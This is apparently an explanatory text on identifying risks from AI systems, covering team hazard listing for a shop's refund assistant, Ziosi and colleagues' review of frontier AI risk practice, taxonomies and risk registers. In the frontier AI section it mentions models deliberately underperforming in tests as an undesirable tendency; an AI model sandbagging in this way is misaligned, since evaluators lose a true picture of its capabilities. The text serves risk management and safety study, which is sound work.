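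Dividing the search may leave people less responsible for what the team misses. The developer may assume that the fraud specialist will think of stolen passwords, and the specialist may assume that the login software deals with them. The experiments with simulated teams cannot show whether this happens, because the readers worked alone. However, an assigned vocabulary gives each person a definite job instead of making everyone responsible for everything, as a shared checklist does. If everyone first lists hazards alone, nobody can leave the obvious ones to somebody else. The shop should still name one person to own the complete record and sign it before the assistant goes live.

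### Risk identification for frontier AI

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare the practices of developers of the most capable general-purpose models with established standards. They find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as help with weapons or AI research, and on undesirable tendencies, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. The frameworks cover less systematically how people deploy a model and what a particular set-up allows it to do (its affordances).

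The language model in the refund assistant is much more dangerous to the shop when it can issue payments than when it can only answer questions, although its capabilities are the same. A company that already has three lists of dangerous capabilities would gain little from a fourth, and probably more from a list of the tools, permissions and users that a model might have. Ziosi and colleagues classify this gap as a shortcoming in implementation, which suggests that companies could start to close it without a scientific breakthrough.

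Ziosi and colleagues are less optimistic about complex interactions and unknown risks. Engineers developed methods such as HAZOP for bounded systems that behave predictably, so they are hard to apply to general-purpose models. The fishbone method, in which analysts start from a bad outcome and work back to its causes, can help when much is uncertain. But it is poorly suited to risks such as competition between companies, where the causes also affect one another. Ziosi and colleagues classify this as a challenge to established risk management and do not propose a solution.

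In a 2023 paper, Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies as a way to reduce blind spots and give people a common understanding of the risks. They also warn that a taxonomy takes a long time to develop and can look complete when it is not. The common understanding is a drawback if companies want to use overlap between evaluators' findings to measure completeness. Two evaluators who learned the field from the same taxonomy will tend to agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how much they have missed.

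Ziosi and colleagues also want a risk register, a company's list of its risks, to record how people identified each risk, what they assumed, and what has changed since the last version, so that auditors can trace decisions. The same information would help with the third step of the shop's procedure. Like other researchers, they recommend caution with incident databases.

A team should keep a hazard on its list for the next review even if a safeguard is already listed beside it. Engineers in older industries know from long experience how often a safeguard fails, but many safeguards for frontier AI are recent, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions.
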